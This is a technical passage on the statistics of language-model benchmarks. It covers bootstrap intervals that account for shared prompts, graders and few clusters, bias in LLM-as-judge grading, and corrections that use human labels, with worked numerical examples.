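Suppose evaluators collect 100 templates and randomly assign a different one to each passage, using the same template for both models. The prompt effects then average out, with a standard error of only 2/√100 = 0.2 points. Model A's standard error falls from 3.14 points to 2.43, and the standard error of the gap falls from 2.30 to 1.75. The models answer no extra questions, and resampling passages is valid again because each passage's template is resampled with it.

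Jo and Wilson apply the same principle in a cluster bootstrap that treats each question and all its rewordings as one cluster. This works if each question gets its own draw of wordings. If all the questions shared 20 templates, the interval would omit the variance term σ²(prompt)/20.

The hard part is obtaining independent templates. If one language model writes all 100 as paraphrases of the same original, they will probably share some of its tendencies, which leaves a weaker version of the single-prompt problem. The templates must also specify the same task. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats a paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion as a different instrument, and suggests that two experts check the wordings for equivalence before data collection.

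Using the same few prompts for every question lets the evaluator see how much each prompt matters, but it gives a very rough estimate of the variance between prompts. If the standard deviation across five prompts is 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1.2 to 5.7, assuming prompt effects are normally distributed. In the rating tutorial's simulated data, four prompts give an estimated variance of 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends using six to ten wordings.

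Messing tested how best to allocate a fixed number of model calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. Asking each question three times with the same prompt was the worst approach, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best allocation. Adding questions helped most at first. Once all 200 were in use, averaging over more prompts kept reducing the error, eventually to about half that of the single-prompt approach.

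### Why no bootstrap is exact for crossed data

When evaluators cross 100 passages with five prompts, each score belongs to two clusters, one for its passage and one for its prompt. Peter McCullagh proved an impossibility theorem for this case in 2000. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* states the theorem for a model in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, a row effect, a column effect and an error, all independent. Under this model, no resampling method from a very broad class gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the overall average. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, points out that this is true even with no missing scores and constant variances.

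The obvious methods all count at least one part of the variance the wrong number of times. A correct method would have a 1 in every column of the next table, where "cell" means one passage's average score with one prompt. The entries omit the usual small-sample factors, (G − 1)/G for passages and (P − 1)/P for prompts.

| What the computer redraws | Passage term | Prompt term | Remaining term |
|---|---|---|---|
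| Single cells | 1/P | 1/G | 1 |
| Whole passages | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole prompts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passages and prompts independently | 1 | 1 | 3 |

McCullagh's theorem rules out an exact bootstrap, but an analyst can estimate the three variances separately, for example with a crossed mixed model, and put them into the formula. A bootstrap is attractive because it doesn't require fitting such a model, and the one in the last row of the table is close enough to exact to be useful.

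### The two-way bootstrap

Owen calls the method in the last row the pigeonhole bootstrap. For the passage suite with five prompts, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 passages with replacement.
2. Separately, draw five prompts with replacement.
3. Keep the answers wherever a drawn passage meets a drawn prompt. If the computer drew a passage twice and a prompt three times, the answers for that combination appear six times.
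4. Recompute the score, or the difference between two models, and store it.
5. Repeat many times and take the standard deviation of the stored results.

The remaining term appears three times because the resampling counts each cell's error three times. Redrawing passages counts it once, because a passage's average over the prompts includes some of that error. Redrawing prompts counts it again for the same reason. Step 3 counts it a third time by copying some cells many times and dropping others.

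Owen's result also covers tables with gaps. Let N be the number of scores, and let ν(A) be the average number of scores in the same row as a given score, including the score itself. Let ν(B) be the same for columns. With row, column and error variances σ²(A), σ²(B) and σ²(E), the two variances are

- true: [ν(A)σ²(A) + ν(B)σ²(B) + σ²(E)]/N
- bootstrap, on average: about [(ν(A) + 2)σ²(A) + (ν(B) + 2)σ²(B) + 3σ²(E)]/N

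The second line applies to large tables with many gaps. In a complete table, the extra 2s disappear but the 3 stays. In both cases the bootstrap usually overestimates the variance, so its intervals are conservative. In the worst case, when the row and column effects are negligible, the standard error is about 1.7 times too large.

Ignoring the structure can cause much larger errors. Owen applied the method to 100 million Netflix movie ratings, where ν is about 56,200 for movies and 646 for customers. A bootstrap that treated the ratings as independent would understate the part of the variance due to movies by a factor of about 56,200. Owen used the two-way version to check whether ratings were higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays. They were higher by about 0.02 stars, which is about eight times the bootstrap standard deviation of the difference.

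With only a handful of prompts, the bootstrap also makes an error in the opposite direction. As with passages, it multiplies the prompt term by (P − 1)/P, so with five prompts that term is 20% too small. Suppose a fifth of the 2.42² from passages belongs to the remaining term. Then the true standard error with five prompts is 2.39 points, and the two-way bootstrap gives about 2.43. The two errors nearly cancel here, but if the prompt effect were much larger, the bootstrap would understate the standard error.

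*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, by Owen and Dean Eckles, extends the method to any number of crossed factors. Instead of drawing levels, it gives each level of each factor a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, then weights each score by the product of its levels' weights. The resulting variance estimate counts a component that depends on a combination of k factors about 2ᵏ − 1 times. If an evaluator crosses passages, prompts and graders, the two-way interactions are counted about three times and the three-way interaction about seven times.

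Random weights suit the very large datasets that Owen and Eckles had in mind, but they can fail when a factor has few levels. One of their options gives each level a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. With five prompts, all the weights would be 0 in one resample out of 32 on average, leaving no data to average. Drawing five prompts with replacement avoids this.

### When people write the prompts

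An evaluator can sample prompts by asking different people to write them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 people on a graduate computer science course. They wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions, some of which were also assigned to others. Ding examined how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether its most common answer is right.

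On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, this correlation was 0.18 lower for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini. Ding resampled people, and then questions within each person, which gave an interval of 0.03 to 0.31 for the difference. This method accounts for dependence within each person's results, but not for dependence between people who worked on the same questions. Ding therefore also resampled questions, which gave an interval of 0.03 to 0.27.

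Both intervals exclude zero, but neither fully covers both sources of dependence. Adding their variances, which counts some noise twice, gives a drop of about 0.18 ± 0.18, so the evidence is borderline. A similar calculation for AIME, a mathematics competition, leaves the drop of 0.26 clearly above zero. A two-way bootstrap would have combined the two sources directly, but it would still have assumed independent prompts. Ding warns that the participants may have exchanged code or discussed the assignment.

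### Resampling only one factor

Humphrey and Swingley (2018), in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, consider two-way methods too conservative in practice. They include all the random effects in the regression but resample only the factor with the most levels. In their simulations with two random effects, the method rejected true null hypotheses at about the right rate, except when the smaller factor had only ten levels.

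They base this choice partly on a 2013 paper by Eytan Bakshy and Eckles, which they cite as showing that allowing for one kind of dependence is enough under the typical null hypothesis. This makes sense if the null hypothesis is that a treatment has no effect on anyone. If A and B are equally good on every passage with every prompt, there is no model-by-prompt interaction, and each prompt's general effect cancels in the gap between their scores.

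But two models can be equally good on average while some templates favour A and others B. The true standard error of the gap with one prompt is then 2.30 points, while resampling passages gives 1.74, so a nominal 5% test would find a false difference about 14% of the time. The simulated random effects that Humphrey and Swingley describe appear to shift whole groups up or down without changing the coefficients under test, so their good results don't cover this case. The argument fails entirely for a single model's score, because there is no second model to cancel the prompt effect.

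### Claims about one model and claims about many

Models A and B stay in every resample, so the interval for their gap applies only to the versions the evaluators tested. A claim such as "language models do worse on long passages" also covers untested models. For that claim, the models are a sample, as the passages are, and having few models limits precision just as having few prompts does.

Suppose a prompting technique raises the scores of six models by an average of 4 points, and its true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of models then contributes 5/√6, or about 2 points, to the standard error, no matter how many questions each model answers. Resampling only the questions would give an interval for the average gain of those six models only.

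Often that is all the evaluator needs. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually select them on purpose and don't intend to generalise to a population of models. The rating tutorial shows how little one can learn about a wider class from a few models. With three models in its simulated data, the estimated variance between models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. For such cases the tutorial suggests, among other options, treating the models as fixed and limiting the claim to those models.

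Even a long list of models may contain few independent ones. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are fine-tuned copies of others. If a study tests 12 models from four families of three, and the intraclass correlation within families is 0.6, the design effect is 2.2, so the 12 models give about as much information as five or six unrelated ones. Families are the natural clusters to resample, but four are too few for a reliable bootstrap.

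The evidence for a family effect is that models from the same family agree with each other more than models from different families do. Agreement alone isn't enough to show that two models are siblings in this sense, because any two models will tend to miss the same hard questions.

Sometimes nearly all models share a weakness. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 leading models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with trained experts' ratings. Hardy and Kim also compared the models' ratings with measures of how much each teacher's pupils learned, and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. They suspect that much of the remaining error comes from similar pretraining.

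For a claim about today's language models, this shared weakness is part of what the study is meant to measure. But for a claim about AI systems trained in a very different way, all 16 models form one cluster, and resampling them would give as little information about those systems as resampling passages gives about other prompts.

### Runs of one model as participants

Psychologists who test language models sometimes treat repeated runs of a model as if they were different people. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money, on a scale from −50 to 50. They ran each model 30 times per condition in their main experiments and called the runs "LLM-participants". Their cluster bootstrap resampled whole runs.

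Redrawing runs correctly handles the many ratings within each run. But all 30 runs repeat the experiment on one model, like testing the same person 30 times in the sleep study. They differ only in which questions were asked, the order of the questions, and the model's random choice of words. More runs would narrow the interval but provide no information about other models.

Marks and Vollberg say their intervals support conclusions only about one configuration of a model with their prompts. They rely on replication across models and conditions for more general conclusions.

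Their results for the model Kimi K2.5 show why the restriction matters. When it rated each outcome in a separate prompt, its fitted rating for a £1 gain was stronger than for a £1 loss by 3.1 points (2.8 to 3.4). When it rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, the loss was stronger by 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.3). Both intervals exclude zero, but the effects have opposite signs. The researchers changed the prompt deliberately, so the difference is larger than one would expect from an incidental rewording, but neither interval accounts for the possibility that a different prompt could reverse the result.

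To make a claim about language models in general, the analyst has to count models. With separate prompts, eight of the nine main models responded more strongly to gains. A sign test that treats the nine as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04. But three of the nine come from OpenAI and two from Meta, and the two Meta models had opposite results. Counting developers instead gives five in favour and one split, which raises the p-value to about 0.06, even though the bootstrap p-values for the eight individual models were all below 0.001.

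## Graders shared across items

The passage suite has one grader, just as it has one prompt template, and the earlier calculations assumed that the grader was always right. A program that checks multiple-choice letters almost always is. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as the grader, and these models make mistakes. Whether a bootstrap accounts for a mistake depends on how many items share it.

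| Grading error | Example | Resampling that captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from item to item | The grader misreads one answer | Items or passages |
| Common to a batch or rubric | The grader is stricter throughout one batch of 50 answers | Whole batches, or all items under one rubric |
| Common to every item | The only grader favours long answers | None |

Independent grading errors make item scores noisier, and the bootstrap interval widens accordingly. If wrong passes and wrong fails don't balance, the errors also shift the average score, and resampling can't detect that shift.

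### A false gap between two equal models

Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time. The grader fails 4% of right answers from either model. It passes 10% of B's wrong answers but 20% of A's, perhaps because A sounds more confident. The expected scores are

- A: 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 73.2%
- B: 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 70.2%

The grader has created a 3-point gap. As with a shared prompt, adding passages only narrows the interval around the wrong value. For the next table, we assume the paired, clustered standard error is still 1.74 points with 100 passages.

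| Passages | Standard error | Typical 95% interval for the gap | Intervals that contain the true gap, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.74 points | −0.4 to 6.4 points | 59% |
| 400 | 0.87 points | 1.3 to 4.7 points | 7% |
| 1,600 | 0.44 points | 2.1 to 3.9 points | Under 0.1% |

A grader with the same error rates for both models does less harm. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

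θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).

Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the last term, so the expected gap in scores is the true gap multiplied by the factor in brackets, called Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.90, J is 0.86, and a true gap of 3 points shrinks to about 2.6. Two equally accurate models still have the same expected score, so a test of no difference remains valid, though it has less power.

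A grader's error rates can differ greatly between real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind (interval 7.9 to 17.3). J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A different grader, Gemma 4 31B, gave nearly the same wrong result. On mathematics questions, the graders were better and the models were almost tied in true accuracy, but both graders still put Gemma about 4 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

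*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that tests on raw grader scores produced too many false positives, even when the graders agreed closely with humans. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. A plausible reason is that when a grader has little random error, even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement lowered the risk but never removed it.

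### Asking the same grader again

Evaluators sometimes grade each answer several times and take the average or the majority verdict. This helps only if the grader's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using seven open-weight models as graders. Each model judged whether each of 250 answers matched a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 ratings.

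On the 150 answers in the balanced part of the benchmark, the intraclass correlation between ratings of one answer was 0.50 to 0.93 among answers with the same true status. By the design effect formula, ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. More ratings would add little, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. For one grader, going from ten ratings to 20 would raise that number from 1.116 to 1.123.

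Treating an item's ten ratings as independent therefore gives a standard error about 2.7 times too small at the median. Resampling items, with each item's ratings kept together, avoids this. It doesn't correct the grader's average error, and neither does a majority vote when the ratings are correlated. In a simulation in which 30% of answers were right, Zhang and Martinez found that a single rating overestimated this share by about 7.5 points. A majority vote of ten ratings removed the error when the ratings were independent, but overestimated the share by 6.6 points at a correlation of 0.5 and by 8.2 points at 0.9.

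### Grading in batches

Putting many answers into one prompt is cheaper because the instructions appear only once, but the grader's verdict on one answer may then depend on the others. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three commercial models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Resampling whole batches gave an interval of 3.9 to 8.9 percentage points for the difference.

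Strictness also varied from batch to batch. For GPT-5.4-mini, the odds of acceptance were nearly three times as high in a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average. Each batch is therefore a cluster, but every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so resampling batches shows only how the verdicts on those proposals might vary. Generalizing to new proposals would require resampling proposals too.

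Suppose the evaluators grade the passage suite five passages at a time, with A's answers in one set of 20 batches and B's in another. If leniency varies between batches with a standard deviation of 4 points, it adds 4 × √(2/20), or about 1.3 points, of error to the gap, and the standard error rises from 1.74 to 2.15 points. Resampling passages would capture only a fifth of the added variance, because it treats 20 shared effects as 100 independent ones. The bootstrap should instead resample the groups of five passages that the evaluators graded together. Putting both models' answers in the same batches in random order would be better still, because most of the batch effect would cancel.

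Li and Ding also argue that averaging verdicts can give the wrong answer about which group of items is better. They simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality, measured in log-odds of acceptance, but with much more variation in one group. A test on average acceptance rates found a difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The rate for a mixed-model test stayed between 3.8% and 5.5%. The two groups did have different acceptance rates, so an evaluator who reports pass rates would be right to find a difference. These findings are false positives only if the target is average log-odds, and the mixed model is the better choice for claims about that target.

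### How many prompts, graders and runs

A generalisability study measures how much each part of the grading process contributes to the error, so that an evaluator can decide what to average over. The evaluator

1. grades a pilot set of responses with every combination of prompt and grader, several times each;
2. fits a crossed mixed model with random effects for responses, prompts, graders and their combinations, leaving variation between runs in the error term;
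3. divides each error variance by the number of prompts, graders or runs that a proposed design would average over;
4. compares designs by the generalisability coefficient, which is the variance between responses divided by the sum of that variance and the remaining error.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through an example with simulated ratings of 120 responses. Real differences between responses made up 67.5% of the variance. The largest source of error, at 9.5%, was that graders disagreed about which responses were better. Variation between runs made up 6.7%.

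| Prompts × graders × runs | Ratings per response | Generalisability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeated runs of one grader agreed at about 0.93, but according to the tutorial, scores become that dependable only with about three prompts and three graders.

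The coefficient describes how well a design ranks individual responses. In a benchmark average, as with shared prompts, the remaining error comes mainly from the general severity of each prompt and grader. In the tutorial's data, one prompt and one grader leave a standard error of 0.37 points on the 0-to-5 scale, however many responses they rate. Using three prompts and three graders reduces it to 0.21.

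Messing reached a similar design with real data from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether AI models respond safely. The choice among three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between graders over particular responses for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three graders without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three graders and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. (With only three graders, these percentages are approximate.)

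### Several graders from different developers

An evaluator who follows this advice can take these steps:

1. Choose graders from different developers, preferably none that made a model under test, since language models can favour their own answers.
2. Have every grader mark both models' answers to every question.
3. Average the marks for each answer, and compute the gap from the averages.
4. Add the variance between graders to the standard error, using the crossed formula or the two-way bootstrap.
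5. Publish the gap under each grader as well, because a sign that changes from one grader to another is a clear warning.

Using a panel of graders helps less than their number suggests, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried the information of 2.18 independent votes (2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which no voting rule could correct. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

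*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Graders still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed, though two graders that differed only in training seed shared more errors than different models usually did. So it helps to use graders from different developers, but they can't establish that a score is accurate.

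The rating tutorial shows how a bias shared by graders can go undetected. Compared with human raters, its simulated graders gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation increase in response length. The combined score still met the usual standards for agreement with humans, and the generalisability study counted part of the bias as real differences between responses. The tutorial detected the bias only by checking whether the gap between the graders' marks and human marks grew with length.

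### Correcting scores with human labels

Human labels on a random part of the suite make it possible to estimate the grader's errors and remove their average effect. For the passage suite, a bootstrap that includes this correction works as follows:

1. Choose some passages at random, and have people grade both models' answers to every question on them without seeing the grader's marks.
2. Draw labelled and unlabelled passages separately, with replacement, keeping all the answers and marks for each drawn passage.
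3. Re-estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the labelled passages in the draw, separately for A and B.
4. Correct each model's score: (score + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).
5. Store the difference between the corrected scores, and repeat.

Step 4 is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, the correction gives (0.732 − 0.20)/0.76 = 70% for A and (0.702 − 0.10)/0.86 = 70% for B, so the false gap disappears. Re-estimating the error rates in every draw matters, as it did for difficulty weights, because estimates from a small labelled set are imprecise.

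Estimating the error rates separately for each model, as in step 3, matters even more. If the evaluator measured the error rates on B's answers and applied them to both models, the false gap would grow from 3 points to 3.5. In Fiedler's biology example, sharing error rates between the models moved the estimate from 12.7 points in the wrong direction to 33.0.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the human average and adjusts it for how the labelled answers compare with the rest:

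corrected score = human average on labelled answers + λ × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on labelled answers).

A version called PPI++ chooses the weight λ to minimise the variance. If the grader is nearly useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate is close to the average of the human grades. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very unstable in that case because it divides by J, which is close to zero.

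Both methods still need human labels. Suppose people grade both models' answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions, A and B truly differ on 21% of questions, and questions are independent. The human grades alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points for the gap. The Rogan–Gladen correction would also give about 3.2, and PPI++ about 2.5, so a corrected gap of 3 points would still not be significant. People would have to grade about 800 of the 1,000 questions for PPI++ to reach the 1.5 points needed, so when two models nearly tie, it is simpler to have people grade everything.

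### Do the corrections work?

Corrected intervals have close to 95% coverage when the labelled answers are chosen at random and the grader is reasonably good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025) simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. Intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction had about 95% coverage at every level of true accuracy. Intervals from the raw scores had almost no coverage, except at the few levels where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out.

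On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits. But Lee and colleagues examined seven graders on this data, and none was good enough for the correction to beat using the human labels alone. Their formula implies that, for a model that scores 70%, a grader equally accurate on right and wrong answers would have to be right about 87% of the time to be worth using, even with unlimited unlabelled answers.

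*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several corrections in simulations. All had coverage near 95%, though Rogan–Gladen's was somewhat higher when there were few labels. Interval widths differed much more, and with a grader that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Arawjo applied PPI++ to nine common significance tests and simulated 2,046 scenarios with no true difference for each test. The false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%, even when several grader biases occurred together. The tests did worse when the labelled items weren't a random sample, for example if people had labelled only the answers that looked doubtful. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels, but found that almost all bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. An interval that depends on 20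 labelled passages is therefore likely to be too narrow.

Even the better method can fail when the grader is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ with Mistral Large as the grader correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval (5.9 to 23.7) that excluded the true lead of 4.8. One comparison can't establish a coverage rate, but Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when J is this low.

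Researchers can also estimate a grader's error rates without human labels, from how often its repeated ratings contradict each other. The usual method assumes that the ratings are independent, so a consistently wrong grader appears accurate. Zhang and Martinez found that this method's 95% intervals for the share of right answers contained the human-labelled value in only 24 of 42 settings, compared with 38 for their own version, which allows for correlation. For poor graders, those with J below 0.2, their version's estimates were still off by 34 points on average. Having people label 10% of the items greatly reduced these errors.

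### Reporting a score as conditional on the grader

Without human labels, the evaluator can report that A scored 3 points higher than B according to a named grader, with an interval for new passages marked by the same grader. This is a claim about the grader's marks, so the evaluator shouldn't present it as a claim that A answers more questions correctly. The report should give the grader's prompt and exact version, because companies update their models without notice, and the evaluator should save the original marks.

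An evaluator with a few labels can also report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, as Fiedler recommends. If J clearly differs between the models, the raw gap isn't trustworthy. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose an earlier check that needs no labels. They add typos, line breaks and synonyms to the grading prompt, and compare the grader with humans only if its ratings stay consistent. A grader that fails is unreliable even under its own prompt, but one that passes could still favour model A every time.

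## When clusters are few or unequal, or outcomes rare

The passage suite has 100 clusters of equal size, and the models' scores are far from 0% and 100%. Many suites have fewer clusters, clusters of unequal size, or scores close to 0% or 100%. The cluster bootstrap still produces an interval for these suites, but it is usually too narrow.

Suppose a benchmark has three question templates with 500 variants of each, and a model scores 60%, 70% and 80% on them. A resample is three templates drawn with replacement, so there are only 10 distinct resamples. A resample has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of containing only the 60% template, and the same chance of containing only the 80% template. Both chances are above 2.5%, so the 95% percentile interval runs from 60% to 80%, the full range of the template scores.

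If template scores come from a symmetric continuous distribution, each one is equally likely to fall above or below the true centre. The range of the three scores misses the centre only when all three fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the "95%" interval has about 75% coverage. Writing another 5,000 variants of the same three templates would measure those templates more precisely, but the interval would still cover the average over all possible templates only about 75% of the time.

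The next table gives the coverage of a normal interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors) when clusters are equal in size and their means are normally distributed. The last column shows how much wider the interval must be to reach 95% coverage.

| Clusters | Distinct resamples | Coverage | Widen by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 75% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 126 | 85% | 1.6 |
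| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 20 | about 69 billion | 93% | 1.1 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²⁸ | 94% | 1.04 |

Part of the shortfall comes from the (G − 1)/G factor in the bootstrap variance. The rest arises because a standard error estimated from a few clusters is very uncertain, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not account for this.

### Coverage in simulations and real benchmarks

*Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (Bai, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting, with counts measured repeatedly on the same people and stronger correlation between measurements closer in time. Percentile intervals from a mixed model with a cluster bootstrap had just under 90% coverage with 15 people, and between 90% and 95% with 50 or 75. Intervals from a regression with a separate intercept for each person and cluster-robust standard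 errors had 80% to 85% coverage with 15 people, around 90% with 50, and between 90% and 95% with 75.

The mixed model's default standard errors were based on the wrong kind of correlation and did much worse than either method, even with 15 people. Having few clusters is therefore a poor reason to ignore clustering.

Qiu measured coverage on real benchmark results. For tests of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, resampling templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. The 85% is below the 90% in the table, probably because the ten templates covered three difficulty levels, leaving only three or four to resample at each level. For tests of 40 SWE-bench tasks, resampling repositories gave 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. The same-side argument predicts 50% for two clusters.

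### Corrections for few clusters

The simplest correction is to multiply the bootstrap standard error by √(G/(G − 1)) and replace 1.96 with the critical value of a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 4.30 for three clusters, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects it is 2.16, so the gap between ranks 8 and 9, with a z-score of 1.96, is below the threshold. In the three-template example, the corrected interval runs from 45% to 95%. An interval this wide is nearly useless, but it reflects how little we can learn about templates in general from only three.

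With unequal clusters, G − 1 degrees of freedom can be too many. The CR2 correction adjusts each cluster's residuals for how strongly that cluster pulled the fitted regression towards itself, and analysts usually combine it with a smaller, estimated number of degrees of freedom. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when there are few clusters. It also recommends reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation.

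An evaluator can also estimate the intraclass correlation from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from separate pilot data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. On tests concentrated in a few templates or repositories, this gave coverage of 93% to 98% for GSM-Symbolic and 94% to 95% for SWE-bench, even with a single repository. But coverage for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, fell to 76% with ten templates. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. The method assumes that the correlation in the earlier results applies to the new model.

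### The wild cluster bootstrap, step by step

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for tests with few clusters. Suppose models A and B answer equal numbers of questions from six templates, and A's leads are 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1 points. With no other predictors in the regression, the test reduces to four steps:

1. Compute the average lead (3.0 points), its clustered standard error (1.06) and their ratio, t = 2.82.
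2. Impose the null hypothesis by keeping or reversing the sign of each template's lead at random, and recompute the ratio, t*.
3. Repeat several thousand times or, with this few clusters, go through every combination of signs. Six templates have 2⁶ = 64.
4. Count the t* values that are at least as far from zero as t.

Six of the 64 combinations qualify, so the p-value is 0.094. The other methods give much smaller ones for the same six numbers:

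| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap standard error, normal distribution | 0.002 |
| Clustered standard error, normal distribution | 0.005 |
| Clustered standard error, t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom | 0.037 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.094 |

The first two p-values are too small because they don't account for how few templates there are. The t-test assumes that the leads are roughly normally distributed, while the wild bootstrap assumes only that their distribution is symmetric. Six templates are too few to check either assumption, so the evidence for A is best treated as weak.

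Swapping the models' labels gives the same result here. If A and B are interchangeable, exchanging their names on any template leaves the data just as likely and reverses the sign of that template's lead. The analyst has to swap the labels for a whole template at once, since swapping them question by question would treat the questions as independent. This permutation test works with any statistic, including a difference in medians, but the wild bootstrap is more convenient when the regression has other predictors.

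Both methods have a minimum p-value of 2/2ᴳ when no leads are zero. With five clusters that is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level, however large the gap.

A leave-one-cluster-out check removes each cluster in turn and recomputes the estimate to see whether the result depends on a single cluster. In the example, the average lead falls to 2.4 points without A's best template and rises to 3.8 without its worst, so no single template produces the lead. If removing one cluster reversed the sign of the estimate, the evaluator should report that alongside any p-value.

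### Two intervals side by side

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how small language models learn to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, the models give the repeated name, John, a higher probability than Mary. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of selected attention heads, components that carry information between words, with an average output and measured how far the prediction shifted towards Mary. They tested each model on 192 items built from only three or four sentence templates.

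One reported interval comes from resampling items, and the other from resampling templates and then items within each template. The first two rows below compare the correct name with the repeated one. The last two use a stricter measure, in which the correct name must also score higher than an unrelated third name.

| Model and measure | Effect | Resampling items | Resampling templates, then items |
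|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, two names | 0.285 | 0.210 to 0.362 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
| 1B, two names | 0.381 | 0.315 to 0.450 | 0.165 to 0.640 |
| 1B, three names | 0.139 | 0.069 to 0.208 | −0.064 to 0.404 |
| 160M (retrained), three names | 0.115 | 0.047 to 0.184 | −0.072 to 0.292 |

Across four models and two measures, all eight intervals exclude zero when the bootstrap resamples only items, but two include zero when it also resamples templates. Publishing both sets of intervals is good practice because the first supports claims about new names in these templates, while the second supports claims about new templates as well.

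The wider intervals are still too narrow for the second claim. With four clusters, the small-sample factor is about 1.9, and widening the intervals by that factor would leave only two of the eight effects clearly above zero. This rough check probably overcorrects, because part of each interval reflects variation between items. The paper's conclusion that these heads copy names rests on stronger evidence from another experiment, which had six to eight templates. All four of its intervals stay above zero after a similar correction.

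### When one cluster dominates

The number of clusters can also be misleading if one is much larger than the others. Suppose that in the earlier suite, where one passage supplies 500 of the 1,000 questions, the other 99 passages supply about five each. A common measure of the effective number of clusters is the squared total number of questions divided by the sum of the squared cluster sizes. For this suite it is about 4. The measure is a fair guide when the intraclass correlation is high.

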